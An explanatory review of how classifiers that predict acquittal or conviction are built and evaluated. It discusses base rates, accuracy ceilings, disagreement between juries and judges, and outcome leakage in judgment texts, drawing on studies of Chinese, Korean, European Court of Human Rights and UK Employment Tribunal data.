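# Evaluating classifiers that predict acquittal or conviction

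## What a legal-outcome classifier does

A legal-outcome classifier is a computer program that takes the text of a court case, or a set of coded facts about it, and assigns the case to one of two outcomes, such as conviction or acquittal in criminal law, or violation or no violation at a human rights court. Researchers usually call this work legal judgment prediction. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the 1950s, when the first attempts used regression on 28 right-to-counsel cases from the US Supreme Court, 14 to fit the model and 14 to test it. By comparison, CAIL2018, a Chinese collection of criminal cases, now holds more than two million.

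*Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) edits a Chinese case in which a man was convicted over felling trees. The offence requires at least 10 cubic metres of timber, and the edited version reduces the quantity to 3, so the correct outcome is acquittal. A language model specialised in law still named a charge. Zhang and colleagues explain that models of this kind could not predict innocence at all, so both versions would end in a charge. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar pair of cases, which share a charge and a setting but differ in one condition of the conduct. The systems tested found the charge established in both.

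These acquittals are constructed; no court acquitted anyone of felling those 3 cubic metres. But the pairs raise the question of whether a classifier, however accurate, responds to the facts that separate the acquitted from the convicted or only to the kind of text that usually accompanies a conviction.

### From judgment to score

Most classifiers start from published judgments, because those are what courts release. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) review 171 papers and describe the usual procedure. Researchers extract the facts section of each judgment as the input and use the verdict from the same judgment as the label, the answer the program should give. They then split the cases into a training set, where the program learns from text and labels together, and a test set, where it receives only the text. The score measures how well its answers on the test set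 match the labels.

Each step involves choices that the final score doesn't show. A recent example comes from employment law, where the steps are the same. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) split 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal into 33,158 separate claims, since one decision can deal with both unfair dismissal and discrimination. Instead of the full judgment, the classifier received a summary of the case facts drawn from it, averaging about 81 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a description of the claim in a few words. A language model, DeepSeek, labelled the 32,030 training claims as won, lost or other, while a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims from the full judgments.

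Jeong and Lee (2026) collected 3,412 South Korean criminal judgments for *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*. They used only judgments from courts of first instance, which try the facts, while higher courts focus on legal interpretation. They found acquittals by searching for keywords, including the stock phrase for "lack of proof of crime", and a police investigator checked the legal ground assigned to each case.

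Some legal-outcome classifiers take as input the facts as the prosecution charged them. In the datasets that Cui and colleagues survey, "facts" instead means the judge's summary of the admissible evidence. Papers therefore use the same word for allegations and findings, which are different things for a classifier to learn from. A judge's summary is also written after the decision and may contain hints of it, a problem known as outcome leakage.

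### How the models reach an answer

The simplest classifiers count words. For each word or short phrase in a fixed vocabulary, the program records how often it occurs in the case, and usually gives less weight to phrases that turn up in nearly every case (the TF-IDF scheme). Watson and colleagues limited the vocabulary to the 5,000 most frequent phrases and settled on runs of three words. Training then attaches a weight to each phrase. Logistic regression adds up the weighted counts and squeezes the sum into a probability:

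p(conviction) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here each x is the count for one phrase, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. If p exceeds one half, the model predicts conviction. A support vector machine also forms a weighted sum, but it chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the two groups of training cases and predicts the outcome from the sign of the sum. Anyone can inspect the weights, which is an advantage, but such a model does not represent quantity. It treats "3 cubic metres" and "10 cubic metres" as two unrelated phrases, and it will separate the felling pair only if the training cases happen to give those phrases sufficiently different weights.

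BERT-type encoders, named after a model that Google released in 2018, take account of word order and context. The encoder splits the text into tokens, gives each token a list of numbers (a vector), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every vector based on the others. The "3" in "3 cubic metres" therefore ends up with a different vector from the "3" in "3 defendants". The encoder has already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text, typically by filling in blanked-out words. Researchers then add a small final layer that turns one vector for the whole text into a score for each outcome, and fine-tune the model by continuing the training on labelled cases. It takes less computation to freeze the encoder and train only a simple classifier on its vectors, as Watson and colleagues did with a support vector machine. The original BERT accepts at most 512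 tokens, so researchers have to shorten long fact sections or feed them in piece by piece.

A prompted large language model needs no training on labelled cases, though researchers can also fine-tune these models. The researcher writes an instruction, pastes in the facts and asks for the outcome. The model computes a score for every possible next token and builds its reply from those scores. Watson and colleagues told DeepSeek to return one of three labels, and tested it with no solved examples in the prompt and with five. Wang and colleagues use the scores directly instead of a written reply. At the position where the answer would appear, they subtract the score for "charge not established" from the score for "charge established", and count a difference above zero as a finding of guilt. This difference, called the margin, is useful for comparing paired cases. Suppose changing 10 cubic metres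 to 3 lowers the margin from 2.0 to 0.5. The model has responded to the change, but not enough to alter the verdict.

Some systems split the prediction into several steps. Jeong and Lee's pipeline follows the order of reasoning in German-influenced criminal law. It checks whether the act meets the definition of the offence, then whether something such as self-defence justified it, then whether the person can be held responsible. It predicts acquittal as soon as one of these steps favours the defendant.

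### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

"Prediction" covers three tasks in this literature. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) drew the distinction, and *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) summarises it. Outcome identification means finding the verdict stated in the full text of a judgment, for which a keyword search is often enough. Outcome categorisation means sorting decided cases by outcome, usually from the facts section with references to the verdict removed. Outcome forecasting means working out how a court will decide from material that existed before the decision.

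In machine learning, a prediction is a model's output on an item that was not in its training data, so all three tasks count as prediction. Lawyers use the word for statements about the future. Medvedeva and McBride point out that lawyers can find the outcome of a decided case by reading the judgment. Only 12 of the 171 papers in their review used data suitable for forecasting.

Medvedeva and McBride object on practical grounds that a lawyer advising a client before the hearing does not have the facts as the judgment will state them. Witnesses change their accounts, each side refines its story to answer the other's, and the judge decides which version to accept and which parts of it matter. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, likewise note that facts determined by a judge are often hard to obtain early in a case.

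Categorisation is still useful for testing. Mumford and colleagues chose it for a study of human readers because, with material from the finished judgment, a mistake is more likely to reflect how the reader assessed the case than a lack of information. The same applies to classifiers. A classifier that cannot tell an acquittal from a conviction using the judge's own account will probably not be able to do so from an indictment. But a classifier that succeeds with the judge's account may still fail with material from before the trial, because the account may have made the task easier.

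### Counting right and wrong answers

A confusion matrix compares the classifier's predictions with the court's decisions. The one below uses invented numbers for 1,000 defendants, 50 of whom the court acquitted.

| | Classifier: conviction | Classifier: acquittal |
|---|---|---|
| **Court: conviction** | 931 correct convictions | 19 false acquittals |
| **Court: acquittal** | 40 false convictions | 10 correct acquittals |

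When the classifier labels both cases in a pair guilty, one case goes in the upper left cell and the other in the lower left. Each row gives one error rate. The false guilty rate is the share of acquitted cases that the classifier labels as convictions, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false acquittal rate is the share of convicted cases that it labels as acquittals, here 19 of 950, or 2%.

Papers often define these rates using "true positives" and "false positives", which can cause mistakes because researchers differ on which verdict counts as positive. Wang and colleagues use the label 1 in their data to mean that the charge is established. Jeong and Lee use it in their Korean dataset to mean not guilty, although their formula for the false guilty rate treats guilt as the positive outcome. Naming the cells by verdict avoids this confusion.

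The base rate is the share of cases that end in a given outcome. In the table it is 95% for conviction and 5% for acquittal. A program that answered "conviction" every time, without any text at all, would be right about 95.0% of these defendants. The classifier in the table is right about 94.1%. (Which measures survive such lopsided numbers is a subject of its own.)

The base rate also affects how far anyone can trust a single prediction. Of the 29 acquittals that the classifier predicts in the table, 10 are correct, about a third. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, were given 500 convicted and 500 acquitted defendants, it would predict 110 acquittals, and 100 of them would be correct.

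This matters because the people who build a dataset generally decide its base rate. Wang and colleagues matched every case that supports the charge with one that does not, so half their cases call for acquittal. In the Korean dataset, 2,121 of the 3,412 cases (about 62%) are acquittals, because Jeong and Lee searched for acquittals and then added convictions for balance. Neither figure is an estimate of how often courts acquit.

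### Why a classifier may fail to separate two cases

When a classifier predicts the same outcome for an acquitted defendant and a convicted one, the classifier may not be at fault. The identical predictions have three possible explanations, each requiring a different remedy.

The text given to the classifier may omit what decided the case. For example, a court may acquit a man of fraud because it did not believe the main witness. If the input is the prosecution's account, it won't mention that doubt and may read just like an account from a case that ended in conviction. Such acquittals are not rare in the Korean data. The courts found the offence itself not established in 1,464 of the 2,121 acquittals, and Jeong and Lee say that insufficient evidence dominates this group. A fuller record might help the classifier in these cases, where a better model would not.

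In other cases, the decisive fact is in the text, but the model doesn't use it or gives it too little weight. The felling case is an example, since "3 cubic metres" appears in the text and the threshold is a matter of law. Jeong and Lee use the term "guilty bias" for a model that tends to predict conviction whatever the exculpatory facts in the text. Fixing this kind of error requires changing the model or its training.

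The third possibility is that the courts differed. One of the real Korean acquittals concerns a driver whose passenger got out, kicked the car door and then punched him in the eye and chest. The driver grappled with his attacker to restrain him, both fell, and the attacker hit his head on the ground and died days later. A court has to judge whether a response like that stayed within the limits of self-defence, and another court could conceivably have convicted on the same account. Mumford and colleagues point to social science research suggesting that judges do not decide on the facts alone. If two courts reach opposite verdicts on identical descriptions, no classifier working from the description can match both.

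A constructed pair comes close to isolating the second explanation, that the classifier fails to use information in the text. The editors put the decisive difference into the text, and legal rules rather than two different judges determine the answers. If the editing is sound, a classifier that labels both versions alike has failed to use that difference. All three explanations remain possible for real acquittals. Giving the same texts to human readers helps narrow them down. If trained lawyers can identify the acquittals and the classifier cannot, the texts contained the information. If the lawyers also fail, the most likely explanation is that the texts lack the information, though disagreement between courts would produce much the same result.

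## Why the same facts can end in either verdict

A criminal court decides whether the prosecution has proved guilt to the standard the law requires, so an acquittal does not establish that the defendant did nothing. Germany's Criminal Procedure Code requires a court that acquits to state whether it found guilt unproved or found the act proved but not criminal. In the first case, the defendant may well have done what the prosecutor alleged. Both cases have the same label in a dataset that records only acquittal or conviction.

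In *McElrath v. Georgia* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court defined an acquittal as any ruling that the prosecution's proof is insufficient to establish criminal liability. Damian McElrath, who had several serious mental illnesses, killed his mother in 2012. For that killing, one jury found him not guilty of malice murder by reason of insanity, and guilty but mentally ill of felony murder and aggravated assault. Georgia's highest court threw out both murder verdicts because they required mental states that could not exist at the same time. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the acquittal stood because nobody may second-guess a jury's reasons for acquitting. A dataset with one row per charge would list this killing three times, once as an acquittal and twice as a conviction.

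### Verdicts and the truth

*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) distinguishes two senses in which a verdict can be correct. A verdict is procedurally correct if the court applied the legal standard properly to the evidence, and omnisciently correct if it matches what an impartial observer with perfect information would decide. If a man committed a burglary but the evidence against him is thin, acquittal is procedurally correct and conviction is omnisciently correct. A classifier trained on verdicts learns what courts decided, which can be wrong in either sense.

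Nobody can check most verdicts against the truth, but Spencer found a way to estimate how often juries get it right. He used 290 US criminal trials in which the judge had also recorded the verdict he or she would have given. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of them, while chance alone would have produced 62%. Suppose both are right with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

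p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, which gives p ≈ 0.87.

This probably overstates how accurate juries are, because judge and jury heard the same misleading witnesses and will sometimes have made the same mistake, which counts as agreement. Using a more detailed model and stronger assumptions, Spencer estimated that about 10% of the convictions were wrong (standard error 3 points). The trials came from four courts and were not a representative sample, so the figures can't be applied to other courts.

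If those juries were right in 87% of cases, a classifier that always predicted the correct verdict would score 87% against their verdicts. A classifier that scored 95% would look better, but it would have to repeat the jury's mistake in at least 8 of every 100 cases.

Wrong labels can also last a long time. Caixin Global's *Top Chinese Court Reveals 819 Defendants Were Found Not Guilty Nationwide* (2019) describes the case of the "five Zhous", five men with the same surname who were convicted of murder in 1999. A court in Anhui province retried the case in 2018 and overturned the convictions, finding they rested on insufficient evidence and dubious witness statements. Until then, a classifier that predicted acquittal for these men would have been scored as wrong.

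### What decides a case and leaves little trace

The verdict often depends on whether the court believes a witness. Under the German code, if proof depends on something a person observed, the court must as a rule hear that person at the trial rather than read out an earlier statement. The judges then decide on the basis of the entire hearing. The charges are written before the trial, so they cannot reflect a witness contradicting herself under questioning.

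Exclusion rules can leave a classifier with more information than the court had. German law forbids reading out a witness's earlier statement to the police if the witness uses a right to refuse testimony at the trial. The indictment, written months before, may still rely on that statement. A classifier given the indictment would then have input that strongly supports conviction, while the judges had to decide without the main evidence.

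Intent is difficult to summarise because the outward events can be identical whether or not the defendant had it. *Fifth Amendment Protections in Not Guilty by Reason of Insanity Adjudications* points out that McElrath did not dispute what he had done; his defence concerned only his state of mind. Even with an exact account of the killing, a reader could not predict the verdict on each charge.

A judgment may discuss a defence outside the part that the classifier receives. When a German court convicts, it must state in its reasons whether it accepted any circumstance raised at the hearing that would exclude or reduce liability. Most classifiers receive the facts section without the reasons. Acquittals can be even less informative, because if nobody appeals, the court need only state whether the charge failed on factual or legal grounds.

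Even people who sat through the same trial can disagree about the verdict. For *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) collected data on trials in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judges recorded their own verdict before the jury returned. Spencer later tabulated these data. In 17.6% of all the trials, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted, and in 5.5% the jury convicted when the judge would have acquitted. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law explained the disagreements. Their data fit the simpler explanation that judges need less proof than juries to convict, with the difference showing in cases where the evidence was of middling strength. The judges' answers had no consequences, which may have made judges more willing to convict on paper. Still, even a complete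 recording of these trials would not have been enough to predict the verdict without some knowledge of who was deciding.

Professional judges disagree less often, at least in public. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) counts the votes at the European Court of Human Rights on 17,604 pairs of a case and an article that the applicant said the state had violated. About 7% of the votes were split, usually with a single dissenter. Xu and colleagues note that this court does not engage in evidentiary reasoning, and they attribute the disagreements mainly to the social and political context of the cases. Judges who deliberate together may persuade each other, so 7% probably underestimates how often they would differ if each decided alone.

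### The luck of the jury

To measure how much the decision-maker matters, researchers have given the same case file to 61 federal judges. Jury selection allows a similar comparison with real defendants, because chance determines who is available to serve. *Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025) uses this randomness to study 567 criminal cases from one large Florida county between January 2015 and September 2017.

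Florida courts draw a random pool of potential jurors for each case. Each side can use peremptory strikes to remove a limited number without giving a reason. The limit is 3 for misdemeanours, 6 for most felonies and 10 if the defendant could face life imprisonment. A defence lawyer who draws an unfriendly pool will tend to use every strike and may still want more. Kostyshak and Sukhatme therefore compared 185 defendants whose lawyers used all their strikes with 125 whose lawyers left one unused. The first group probably drew less friendly pools on average.

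The share of pending charges that ended in conviction was about 12 percentage points higher in the group that ran out of strikes. The difference was 18 to 20 points for Black defendants and 4 to 7 points for everyone else. The smaller difference was not distinguishable from zero, but the sample was too small to establish that the effect differs by race.

The difference could arise because weak lawyers both use more strikes and lose more cases, but it persisted when Kostyshak and Sukhatme looked only at public defenders, and when they adjusted for the lawyers' experience, the presiding judge and the kinds of evidence in the police affidavits. They also compared lawyers who stopped one strike short with lawyers who stopped two short. Neither group had hit the limit, so the theory predicts little or no difference between them, and Kostyshak and Sukhatme found none.

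The result is less certain for the kind of label that classifiers use. Among cases that went to a jury verdict, the effect shrinks and loses statistical significance if a guilty verdict on any one charge counts as a conviction. Still, the 12-point effect probably understates the role of luck, because some lawyers who used every strike didn't want another, and including them dilutes the comparison. Kostyshak and Sukhatme do not know who committed the crimes, so they cannot say which juries were correct. But a text that covers only the charge and the evidence contains no information about which jury a defendant drew, so a classifier cannot take it into account.

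### The best score any classifier can reach

These effects limit accuracy, and the limit can be calculated exactly. Suppose courts convicted in a fraction q of a group of cases whose texts differ in no way that carries information about the verdict. A classifier that predicts conviction for every case in the group is right in a fraction q of them, and one that always predicts acquittal is right in 1 − q. Mixing the two answers at random gives a score in between, so the highest possible accuracy on the group is the larger of q and 1 − q.

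Adding up over all groups gives the ceiling:

best possible accuracy = Σ s × max(q, 1 − q)

Here s is each group's share of all cases. If the text determines the verdict, q is 0 or 1 and the group contributes its whole share to the ceiling. The ceiling is below 100% if any group contains both verdicts.

In an invented set of 1,000 cases, the text settles the verdict in 600, of which 30 are acquittals. The other 400 have indistinguishable texts, but 300 of them (75%) ended in conviction and 100 in acquittal. That makes 870 convictions and 130 acquittals overall, so a program that always predicts conviction is 87% accurate without using the text.

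A perfect classifier gets all 600 of the settled cases right. For the other 400 it has to choose a policy:

| Prediction for the 400 unclear cases | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Acquittals found, of 130 | Convictions labelled as acquittals, of 870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always conviction | 90% | 30 | 0 |
| Acquittal for a random quarter | about 85% | about 55 | about 75 |
| Always acquittal | 70% | 130 | 300 |

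The first policy has the highest possible accuracy, three percentage points above the program that reads nothing, but it misses 100 of the 130 acquittals, a false guilty rate of 77%. The second policy predicts acquittals among the unclear cases as often as they occur, and it is less accurate than the program that reads nothing. A classifier that can report probabilities is most useful if it gives each of the 400 unclear cases a 75% chance of conviction.

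The 100 acquittals that the 90% classifier wrongly labels as guilty have no exculpatory facts in their texts, so it ignores none, even though its errors make it seem severely biased towards guilty verdicts. A high false guilty rate on real cases is therefore not enough to show that a model disregards the defence.

A larger model or more training cases would not raise this ceiling, but a fuller input might. If a fuller record made the verdict clear in half of the unclear cases, with the same mix of verdicts, the ceiling would rise to 95% and the classifier would find 80 acquittals. If a paper reported 97% on the original 1,000 texts, the points above the ceiling would have to come from luck or from information that shouldn't be in the texts, such as hints in facts that the judge wrote after the verdict.

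With real cases, nobody knows which texts are indistinguishable, and the model's own uncertainty is not a reliable guide. A model may be uncertain because the case itself is open or because the model lacks knowledge. Machine-learning researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Xu and colleagues treat split votes as aleatoric, but they chose not to measure aleatoric uncertainty directly in their models because the usual measures combine both kinds.

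### What human readers can tell from the facts

Researchers can also give the texts to people. Mumford and colleagues recruited 41 final-year students to judge cases under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Eleven studied computer science and had no legal background. Twenty were law students who had not studied the Convention in a dedicated module, and ten were law students who had studied it or had worked on Article 6 cases. The students read the circumstances of a case and predicted violation or no violation, then read the relevant law and predicted again. On average, each student judged about 44 cases over eight paid hours.

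The students' pooled accuracy was 0.511, close to the 0.5 expected from a coin flip. Because 60% of the cases they read were violations, answering "violation" every time would have scored 0.60. The average student's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.079. MCC measures the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. Legal training made no significant difference. The group with the most relevant background scored 0.483 and the computer scientists 0.491. Reading the law raised accuracy from 0.499 to 0.523, which was not significant either. The students did better after seeing eight solved examples, but their scores stayed low.

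Mumford and colleagues conclude that descriptions of the facts are not enough for accurate classification. Their study only partly supports this, mainly because no practising experts took part. The students performed at chance level, but this may reflect their lack of skill rather than a lack of information in the texts, and the researchers acknowledge that real expertise could improve the results substantially. The study also covered only one article of the Convention. The students' failure still lends the conclusion some support, because they read facts taken from finished judgments, which should have made the task easier.

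Studies with more experienced readers give very different numbers. For *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), two legal experts predicted the outcomes of 1,371 UK employment tribunal cases from the facts and claims, and scored between 0.67 and 0.69, depending on the measure. They also marked their low-confidence predictions, where usually the text gave too little information or the claims were complex. *ClassActionPrediction* (2022) reports an accuracy of 53% for company legal experts and final-year law students, who read 200 US class actions and predicted whether the plaintiff would win. The same paper cites a study in which five experts agreed with the Indian Supreme Court in 94% of cases, and one from Brazil in which every model tested beat 22 highly skilled experts.

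A range from 53% to 94% can't show how predictable law is in general, because the courts, texts and readers all differed. The Brazilian result also shows that human performance is not an upper limit, since a model can pick up patterns that experts miss, whether or not those patterns are related to the law. Human scores are useful for comparison with a model's scores on the same texts.

### Starting from the evidence

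If the input limits how accurate a classifier can be, researchers can also change the input. Liu and colleagues built a dataset that contains the evidence each side submitted as well as the facts the court found. It covers 657 Chinese civil cases of ten types, including leases, inheritance and personal injury. For each of the plaintiff's claims, a model must predict whether the court will fully support, partly support or reject it.

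One lease dispute depended on when a restaurant tenant had moved out. The landlord's evidence indicated that the tenant was still there on 7 July 2023, but the tenant produced a closure application and a chat record that gave 31 May. The court found that the tenant had not left before 7 July and owed rent for June. A model given the evidence has to resolve this conflict, which is already settled if the model is given the court's facts instead.

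Liu and colleagues call that intermediate step legal fact prediction. The model first writes out the facts it expects the court to find, and then predicts the judgment from those facts together with the evidence and claims. They compared this with predicting straight from the evidence and with predicting from the court's own facts. These are the averages for four general-purpose models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024:

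| What the model receives | All cases | Defendant submitted evidence | Defendant submitted none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 46.7% | 43.6% | 51.6% |
| Evidence and predicted facts | 48.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| The court's facts | 50.5% | 45.9% | 57.5% |

Predicting "fully supported" every time would be right for 38.7% of claims, so none of these scores is impressive. Newer models may well do better. The differences between the rows are more informative than the scores themselves. Providing the court's facts raised scores by less than four points on average, and providing predicted facts achieved a little over a third of that gain. Counter-evidence from the defendant had a larger effect, lowering scores by about eight points with evidence alone and nearly twelve with the court's facts. Contested cases remained harder to predict even after the judge had resolved the factual conflict.

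The order of the evidence also affected the models' predictions, though it should not matter. When Liu and colleagues changed the order, predictions shifted towards the party whose evidence came last. GPT-4o's accuracy was 48.8% with the defendant's evidence last and 42.2% with the plaintiff's last.

This is closer to what a lawyer has before trial, but Liu and colleagues extracted the evidence from published judgments, where the court had already summarised it and probably dropped much of the detail. The dataset also contains no criminal cases, so results on it don't measure how well a model would predict an acquittal from the prosecution's evidence and the defence's reply.

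## How outcomes leak into case texts

Outcome leakage occurs when a classifier's input contains information that exists only because somebody already knew the result. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) treats it as an instance of data leakage, a machine-learning fault that affects hundreds of papers across scientific fields. A model whose input contains the answer scores higher than it would on undecided cases. Legal research is prone to this fault because it usually relies on published judgments, which are written after the outcome is known.

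### Routes from the verdict to the input

The most obvious leak is a sentence that states the result. Watson and colleagues give the example of a fact summary in which a claim "was struck out". Deleting the final section of a judgment is not enough if the judge also mentions the result elsewhere. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues note in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021) that an early study of the European Court of Human Rights by Aletras and colleagues left some of the court's own arguments in the input, and that its scores were too high. Jeong and Lee found acquittals by searching for the Korean stock phrase for "lack of proof of crime", and a classifier can do the same if the phrase is left in its input.

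Findings can reveal the outcome without naming it. A tribunal writes that it did "not accept" some evidence, or that a party "failed to establish" an allegation, only after it has weighed the case. In criminal judgments, the way the court phrases the facts may alone reveal the outcome. In an invented theft case, a court that convicts writes, "The defendant took the phone from the victim's bag," while a court that acquits on the same evidence writes, "According to the prosecution, the defendant took the phone from the victim's bag." A program that counts the words "according to the prosecution" can separate the two cases without using any facts about the theft.

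Selection of facts is harder to detect, because each sentence may reveal nothing about the verdict on its own. *Does Lawyering Matter?*, quoted by Medvedeva and McBride, describes the facts in judgments as "highly selective summaries of the original case record", which the decision-makers write to be consistent with the decision. The study avoids this problem by predicting US summary judgments (rulings without a full trial) from the briefs that the parties filed. Suppose a defendant has an alibi witness. A judge who disbelieves the witness may write one line about the alibi, while a judge who believes her may write a page. The alibi existed before the trial, but the length of its description depends on the verdict, and searching the text for forbidden phrases would not detect this.

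Coded variables can also leak the outcome if someone filled them in late. Medvedeva and McBride discuss a model for construction disputes that uses the value of the claim. That value could be the claimant's original demand or the sum determined during the proceedings, and only the original demand exists at the start. Some systems ask the user to supply variables that only a judge can authoritatively decide, so the input already includes part of the decision.

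Whether a field recorded late in a case is a leak depends on when the user wants the prediction. Medvedeva and colleagues describe an experiment by Branting and colleagues on complaints of misconduct against US lawyers, where the task was to predict whether the bar association would investigate. Results were scored with F1, which combines the share of cases given a label that deserve it and the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. The text of the complaints gave an F1 of 0.52 at best, and adding codes assigned by intake staff raised it to 0.70. Those codes are legitimate inputs for a prediction made after intake, but they aren't available to someone still writing the complaint.

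### How many papers are affected

The review by Medvedeva and McBride covers 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023. Only 12 of them (about 7%) used data suitable for forecasting, and 7 of those 12 worked from text. Another three might have qualified, but their data were private, so outsiders could not check. Some of the remaining papers gave the model the court's reasoning as well as the facts section.

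Kapoor and colleagues say more bluntly that many of these papers "predict" the verdict from a text that contains it. That is too strong for papers that used only the facts section, where the researchers had at least tried to remove the verdict. The survey shows that a leak could have reached the input in about 156 papers, but not that one did in each of them or how much difference it made.

Papers with suitable data report accuracies between 56% and 79%, while others claim 98% for the European Court of Human Rights and 99% for French courts. But these papers also differ in their courts, labels and amount of data. Suitable documents are also often one-sided, such as the plaintiffs' claims used in a study with 67% accuracy and the complaints used in one with 61%. To measure how the choice of document affects accuracy, researchers need to keep the cases the same and change only the text.

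### The same cases before and after judgment

When the European Court of Human Rights asks a government to respond to an application, it publishes a "communicated case", which summarises the events as the applicant describes them and lists questions for the government. This often happens years before the ruling. Medvedeva and colleagues matched communicated cases to their final rulings, then trained each model twice on the same cases, once with the communicated text and once with the facts from the final judgment. Each model predicted whether the Court found at least one violation.

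For rulings from 2019, a neural model called H-BERT scored 0.92 on the judgment facts and 0.64 on the communicated cases. (H-BERT encodes each numbered fact separately and then combines the results.) The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes. Medvedeva and McBride quote this pair of numbers in their survey, and it is the most striking one available. The other years, and a support vector machine (SVM) that counts phrases of one to five words, give a fuller picture:

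| Year of ruling | SVM, judgment facts | SVM, communicated case | H-BERT, judgment facts | H-BERT, communicated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

H-BERT's fall of 28 points in 2019 was well above the 16 to 18 points of the previous three years. In 2020 the scores on judgment facts collapsed, which reversed the order. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length of the cases, their vocabulary and the mix of countries, found nothing unusual, and treat that year as an unexplained anomaly. In the other four years, the judgment text raised scores by 11 to 28 points.

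### How much of the fall is leakage

Medvedeva and colleagues suspect that the ruling affects how the Court words the facts. The facts sections were slightly longer than the communicated cases (about 2,000 words against 1,800), so they cut text from the middle of each section until the lengths matched. The SVM's scores barely fell. The 100 phrases to which the SVM gave the most weight averaged about 2.5 words in the judgments and 1.4 in the communicated cases. Longer phrases would be expected if the Court uses stock wording for particular results.

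But two texts of equal length can contain different information. The communicated case has only the applicant's side, while by the time of the judgment the government has replied and the Court has examined the matter. For example, a prisoner may complain that he had three square metres of space, and the government may later produce records showing six. Those records are a good reason to expect no violation, but a model that receives only the communicated case does not have them. Its lower score is then due to missing information, not to the removal of leakage.

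The same limit applies to working forecasts. In *JURI SAYS*, Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues present a website that forecasts the Court's rulings from communicated cases and shows its predictions beside the actual decisions. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, warns that such predictions are based on an incomplete account of what the judges considered.

Medvedeva and colleagues point out that on communicated cases the models scored better for violations than for non-violations, which fits the explanation that the input is biased towards the applicant. This is weak evidence, because violations were more common in the test sets and that alone tends to raise their F1. In 2019, H-BERT correctly classified a slightly larger share of the non-violations (67%) than of the violations (63%).

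H-BERT, however, received only the first eight facts of each case, cut to 128 tokens each, and opening facts are generally about the procedure and the applicant. If so, much of the government's evidence probably never reached the model, and fuller evidence is a poor explanation for a score of 0.92. The type of document may also have revealed the outcome. The "no violation" group includes applications that the Court rejected as inadmissible on the merits, and these end in a decision instead of a full judgment. If the two kinds of document present facts differently, a model could learn to recognise the format.

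An experiment that separated the explanations would need a third input, combining the applicant's complaint with the government's written reply, both from before the ruling. Any improvement over the complaint alone would come from information the complaint lacked. The remaining gap in accuracy between this input and the judgment's facts would be mostly leakage, plus whatever the Court found out for itself. Liu and colleagues came close to this experiment with their Chinese civil cases. GPT-4o's accuracy was 50.7% with the parties' evidence and 55.8% with the court's facts, a much smaller gap than the European one. But GPT-4o was not trained on these courts' judgments, so it had less chance to learn which phrases accompany which results.

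### Leakage inside UK Employment Tribunal decisions

Most courts don't release anything like a communicated case, so Watson and colleagues kept judgments as their source and tried to measure the leakage in them. Claimants won 39.5% of the 33,158 claims and lost 48.8%. The other 11.7% had no final result yet, for example because the tribunal wanted more evidence. Losses include claims that the claimant withdrew or settled, and nobody could reliably infer a withdrawal or settlement from an account of the claimant's dismissal.

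The fact summaries came from an earlier project, in which a language model had written them with instructions to leave out the outcome. It didn't always succeed. Two law PhD students who specialise in employment law read the inputs for the 1,128 test claims, and at least one of them marked a leak in 289 (25.6%). They also predicted the outcome of each claim from the same inputs as the models. The table gives their results, those of the models, and those of three further experiments with suspect phrases:

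| Classifier or reader | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| SVM on counts of three-word phrases | 62.27 |
| SVM on vectors from a frozen encoder | at most about 62.3 |
| DeepSeek with five solved examples | 54 |
| DeepSeek with no examples | 47 |
| Human experts | about 51 |
| 200 suspect phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Suspect phrases removed at test time | 60.85 |
| Suspect phrases removed before training | 61.62 |

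A program that always answered "loss" would score about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole collection. Watson and colleagues write that all the models beat the experts, but DeepSeek without examples scored lower than the experts. The experts scored well below the 67 to 69 that experts reached in the earlier tribunal study, which covered whole cases instead of single claims.

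Almost every classifier did substantially better on the 289 leaky claims than on the 839 clean ones. The exception was a model that counted single words, which scored 0.01 lower on the leaky claims, on a scale from 0 to 1. Watson and colleagues explain that it takes several words together to reveal a result, as in "was unfairly dismissed". That is plausible, although a single word like "succeeded" could also reveal the result.

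DeepSeek sorted the phrase-counting model's 5,000 phrases into explicit leakage, implicit leakage and no leakage, as a check on what the model relied on. It was not told the outcomes or the weights. It flagged 200 phrases (4%) as leakage. The phrase-counting model had given unusually large weights to some of these, including "claimant failed to", which it treated as a sign of a loss.

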